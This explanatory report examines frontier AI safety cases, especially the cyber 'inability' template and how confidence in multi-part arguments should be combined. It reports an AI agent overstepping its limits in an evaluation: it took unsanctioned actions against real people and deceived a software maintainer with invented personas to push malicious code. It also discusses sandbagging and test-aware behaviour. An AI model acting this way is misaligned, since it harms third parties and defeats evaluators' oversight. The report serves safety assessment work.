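The argument faces serious defeaters: some people keep their best techniques secret (D8.1), and a government may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of vulnerabilities (D8.2). Goemans and colleagues answer both by recommending conservative thresholds, so that a somewhat better attacker still could not do serious harm, but they do not say how conservative the thresholds should be. AISI has since shown that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A safety margin chosen under one limit may therefore disappear when an attacker uses more computing power.

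Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of 2024 "very unlikely to be capable of such deceptive behaviour" as sandbagging. They offered fine-tuning as evidence against it, and listed as defeaters that fine-tuning can fail to bring out a hidden ability (D8.2) and that a model's capabilities might jump suddenly (D8.3). They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse.

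The last side-claim, C8.x, is that the list of reasons for a misleading score is complete. Goemans and colleagues leave this as an assumption, along with the claim that tasks and thresholds are the only aspects of a proxy test that matter (C5.x). *Declare and Justify* (2024), published the same month, calls on developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. The template states these two assumptions but does not defend them. Goemans and colleagues are aware of this, and suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

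The paper also acknowledges that its thresholds measure an attacker's skill and ignore the number of attacks. A model that helps one apprentice attack a thousand targets in a week passes if it doesn't raise the apprentice's skill level. This omission has become more serious as prices have fallen. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At the lower price, the template's $1,000 budget for an attacker would pay for about 840 attempts.

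### Whether a frontier model could still pass

Goemans and colleagues wrote the template with the models of 2024 in mind. According to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the post that accompanied the paper, the argument works for sufficiently weak systems, but confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds. Near the thresholds, small errors in the tests matter much more.

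Models began to complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and expert-level tasks in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report defines an apprentice as somebody with less than a year's experience, which is a lower standard than the template's. A model can also complete some apprentice-level tasks without matching an apprentice across a whole suite. But the expert-level tasks typically require at least ten years' experience.

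Results on longer attacks soon followed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation on which GLM-5.2 later stalled. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in.

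On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

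Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so switching them off is the right way to test it. The result is weakened by the missing defenders, the head start, and the use of a simulated company network rather than a power grid. Nobody has shown C3.1 to be false, but in a safety case the developer has to show that it is true. It is hard to imagine what evidence would convince a reviewer that GPT-6.2 Astra cannot bring a data analyst up to the level of a junior hacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would not help its developer much either, because Zero Energy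 is so far above apprentice level that a model can fail it and still be well past the template's threshold.

Anthropic, for example, no longer relied on the argument that its model was not capable enough to be dangerous. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious software vulnerabilities.

The tests have also become risky to run. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators had run one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software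 project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved with correct instructions.

None of the template's risk models would have covered this incident, because each begins with somebody who wants to attack a target, and the people at AISI only wanted a test result. Goemans and colleagues called attacks by autonomous systems speculative and left them for later research.

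The incident also undermines the template's treatment of sandbagging. Mythos 5 deceived people to reach its goal without being told to, so developers can no longer assume that frontier models are incapable of strategic deception, even though the model was not holding back in this case and if anything tried too hard. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being tested. If models adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test, C8.2 needs much stronger evidence than it did in 2024. By December 2025, AISI had compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

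AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Restricting internet access is sensible, but it makes C5.1 harder to support, because real attackers can use the whole internet. The pause also meant that for about two months a developer could not have relied on AISI for independent evidence about the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

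Inability arguments matter most for open-weight models, because anybody can remove their safeguards. In its July comparison, AISI found the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' capabilities, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it remained well behind the leading American models. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive in the spring or summer of 2027, but AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability.

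## Whether partial arguments add up to adequate assurance

When a developer can no longer show that its model is too weak to do harm, it has to build a safety case from several arguments, none of which is strong enough alone. How much assurance these arguments provide together depends on how the developer combines them.

### Three ways to combine arguments

Some conclusions in a safety case depend on several sub-claims all being true. In the cyber template, the model must pose no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks and none through novel ones, and the conclusion fails if either claim is false. Suppose a case rests on ten such sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence in the whole case should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the reviewer doesn't know how they are related, the chance that at least one is false is still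 at most ten times 5%, or 50%, so confidence in the whole case should be at least 50%.

Legs are separate lines of argument for the same claim, so the claim can still have support if one fails. Suppose that each of two legs has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both legs fail 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each leg's 10% comes from a single flaw that would ruin both. The flaw is present 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each leg fails on its own about 5.3% of the time, so both fail by coincidence in only about 0.3% of all cases. In total, both legs fail about 5.3% of the time, more than five times what a reviewer who assumed independence would expect.

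Risks in different domains add up even when every argument is sound. Suppose a developer correctly shows that its model carries half the total permitted risk in each of ten domains, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The total can be five times the limit. The developer could avoid this by dividing the limit among the domains in advance and showing that the risk in each stays within its share, but only if it can measure the risks.

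The three 2024 works deal with parts of this problem. Irving hopes that sketches can serve as building blocks for full cases, but gives no rule for combining them or for weighing an experiment against a mathematical argument. He didn't expect the 2024 sketches to give high confidence, since their purpose was to find out what was missing.

Buhl and colleagues require sub-claims that together imply the safety case's objective, and ask the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion. They note that evidence rarely proves a claim with certainty, and cite several methods for modelling the uncertainty without choosing one. If a developer reported 95% confidence in each of ten claims and 95% in the conclusion, a reviewer would need to find a method elsewhere to check the second figure.

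Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as true or false, so a claim with enough evidence counts as completely true. They also assume that if the risk in each domain is acceptable, the total risk is acceptable too. This assumption is part of a side-claim in their template, C1.X, which they expect developers to support with outside assessments or standard hazard analyses. But an outside assessor would need to know the size of each risk to add them up, and the template has only qualitative limits. Goemans and colleagues leave open how "different sources of inadequate evidence can be synthesised into adequate evidence".

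### Flaws that several claims share

The template lets evaluators use two task suites and run them in several ways. Each way of running the tests covers a different route to harm, and the model has to score below the threshold in all of them, so they are not separate arguments for the same conclusion. A reviewer may still be tempted to treat many low scores as independent confirmations.

Weak elicitation is the main reason not to assume that partial arguments add up to adequate assurance. If the evaluators have missed a tool or prompting technique that would help the model, its scores will be too low on both suites and in every automated setup, so twenty low scores will be little better as evidence than one. If the same team uses the same methods to test whether the model can help with biological weapons, those scores will be too low as well, and the developer will underestimate several of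 the risks it has to add up.

Other parts of the template also share causes of failure. The developer cites fine-tuning as evidence both that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model was not underperforming on purpose, so unsuccessful fine-tuning weakens both claims. Commercial pressure could bias both the choice of tasks and the decision to withdraw the model. The safety margin from conservative thresholds has to cover both secret elicitation techniques and private datasets, and an attacker with both might use up all of it.

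A shared cause can raise confidence when several claims must all hold. If one fact decided all ten sub-claims in the first illustration, they would be true or false together, and confidence that all ten hold would be 95% instead of 60%. It makes extra legs less useful, though, because two legs that depend on the same fact support a conclusion no more than one leg does. A developer therefore can't judge the strength of its safety case just by counting arguments, and fixing one shared flaw may improve the case more than adding another test.

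### Multi-legged arguments in the nuclear industry

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone wrote a safety case for a language model. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used two lines of argument, called legs, to support a claim about the software in the reactor's protection system. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, observed that engineers had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence they justified. If two legs were independent and each gave 90% confidence, together they would give 99%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood thought such independence unlikely in practice.

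They also showed why more of the same evidence soon stops helping. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, and the tests are representative of real use, engineers can be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But if they are only 99% sure that the tests are representative, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the tests are not, their doubt is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 2% instead of 1%. Further tests can shrink only the first term. Similarly, more hacking challenges would not reduce an evaluator's doubt about elicitation.

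A second leg helps most when it doesn't depend on the assumption in question. Bloomfield and Littlewood allow that engineers who know the weaknesses of one leg might design another to avoid them, so that the two fail together less often than independent legs would. Such a leg is hard to build for frontier models. Goemans and colleagues mention that developers can track trends across a family of models to check for sudden jumps in capability. But trends in test scores depend on the same elicitation as the tests, and trends in how well the models predict their training text, which don't depend on it, are only loosely related to hacking skill.

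Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a safety argument with two legs. In one leg, engineers run the software many times, and an "oracle" (whatever decides whether each result is correct) finds no failures. In the other, they prove mathematically that the software meets its specification. The oracle is more likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong, so the legs are not independent, even though they look very different. Littlewood and Wright represented these connections in a Bayesian belief network, a model of how uncertain facts depend on one another. In a plausible example, testing and proof together left a third as much doubt as testing alone.

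They also found that a second leg can support the claim completely and still lower confidence in it. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI. If a model does badly on a second suite of tests, including tasks that much weaker models can solve, evaluators may suspect that it was holding back on the first suite as well.

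### Putting numbers on the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues suggested giving each claim a probability and carrying them up to the argument's top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on part of the Goemans template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

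In the first of Assurance 2.0's three stages, the developer makes a positive case in which each step follows logically from the claims and side-claims below it. The developer also weighs each item of evidence by how much it changes the probability of a claim. If reviewers already thought a claim 95% likely, a test that raises the figure to 96% adds little, even though 96% is high. A second item of evidence adds most when someone who has seen the first would still be surprised by it if the claim were false.

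Next, critics look for defeaters. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks and any claims that rest on that claim count as unsupported. Barrett and colleagues want critics from the safety case team, the rest of the company and outside the company. They mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

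In the last stage, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether the risk from each is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts into three types: reasoning that isn't strictly deductive, weaknesses in the evidence, and valid steps that don't fit the circumstances. Barrett and colleagues propose a fourth type for outside events the developer can't control.

Barrett and colleagues had trouble applying this stage to novel cyber attacks, for which the template relies on monitoring. If some doubt remains about whether the monitors would notice such an attack within a day, the developer must estimate how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do. This is hard when nobody has imagined the attack yet. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, but do not work out what that argument would look like.

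For their numerical example, Barrett and colleagues expanded the template's claim about novel attacks into a promise that the developer will detect one and take the model offline within seven days. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. With the side-claims, this fragment has seven elements, to which they gave made-up confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the seven figures gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence was zero.

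Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in every element to reach 95% for the fragment. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these claims, and the full template has many more claims. They also mistakenly say that the second method, adding up doubts, gives an exact answer when the doubts are independent. It is exact only when no two doubts can be true at once, and otherwise it gives a worst case. The mistake doesn't affect their figures.

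One possible source of real confidence figures for developers is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues tried it with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in place of human experts, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the human forecasters' did. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was true. Seven of the estimates ranged from 62% to 73%, and the eighth, for the possibility that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning, was 19%.

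If those eight estimates were right and independent, the chance that all the defeaters are false would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters with further work. The estimates deserve little trust. The panel gave similar answers each time it ran, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

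Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for comparing the effects of settling different doubts, but not for producing a final figure that anyone should rely on. When they supposed that the developer could settle the doubt about detecting attacks in time, overall confidence rose from 17% to 25%. Settling the doubt about whether executives would shut the model down raised it only to 20%. A safety team with limited time would therefore look at detection first. Barrett and colleagues think a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic aim.

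### Choosing the right rule

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending multiplication and adding up doubts for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that both methods produce very low figures and take little account of what the argument actually says. They now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims are related. This table shows what their rules give for three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

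| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, relation unknown | Add up the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply the confidences, given that the earlier claims hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Take the average | 85% |
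| One covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent legs for one claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

For the third row, Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the later claims become more likely if the earlier ones hold. The inputs are otherwise the same, so the choice of rule can matter far more than a few percentage points of confidence in any one claim.

The result for the cyber fragment is still low under the new rules. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the fragment and found that multiplication was correct here, because the developer can't respond to an attack that it hasn't detected. They got about 22%, which is slightly higher than Barrett and colleagues' figure because Bloomfield and Rushby left out one side-claim.

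The averaging rule suits situations that exclude one another, such as a machine that faces one hazard, another hazard or both together. Overall confidence is then the average of the confidence in each situation, weighted by its probability. The cyber template's risk models don't exclude one another. An AI model might help a beginner write phishing emails and also help an apprentice build malware, and either could be enough to make the safety claim false. If confidence is 95% for each of ten risk models, averaging gives 95% overall, but the correct figure is about 60% if the claims are independent.

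The rule for legs can also produce less confidence than one leg provides alone. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing supports a claim with 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code supports it with 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the legs really are diverse enough, and get just under 90%. They take this to show that diversity adds little when its justification is weak, but a reviewer who doubts that the legs are independent doesn't have to discard both and could keep the 95% from testing.

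### The case for and against numbers

Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) had a negative view of quantitative methods like these, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. Engineers worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

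Earlier critics had also constructed examples in which averaging hides one very weak claim among nineteen strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 reviewers must accept every claim as true before anyone calculates anything, so they would already have rejected the weak one. That is a good answer if confidence in the weak claim is 10%, but it is less convincing at 70%, because somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, and Barrett and colleagues found no threshold for this in the method.

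But describing confidence in words can mislead as badly as using numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for treating confidence formally because engineers can rarely be certain a safety claim is true. Expert judgement will still be necessary, but stating it as a number gives other experts something definite to dispute.

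Quantifying a safety case can also show how much of the risk comes from the chance that its argument is wrong, which a purely verbal case can hide. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate overall risk by combining the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong, weighted by the probability that it is right or wrong. For example, a developer might be 95% confident in an argument that, if correct, shows that its model just meets GovAI's illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year. If the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. The developer would need 99.99% confidence in the whole argument just to bring the risk from that doubt down to the limit. Barrett and colleagues thought that even 99.3% confidence in a single element would be extremely difficult to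 reach.
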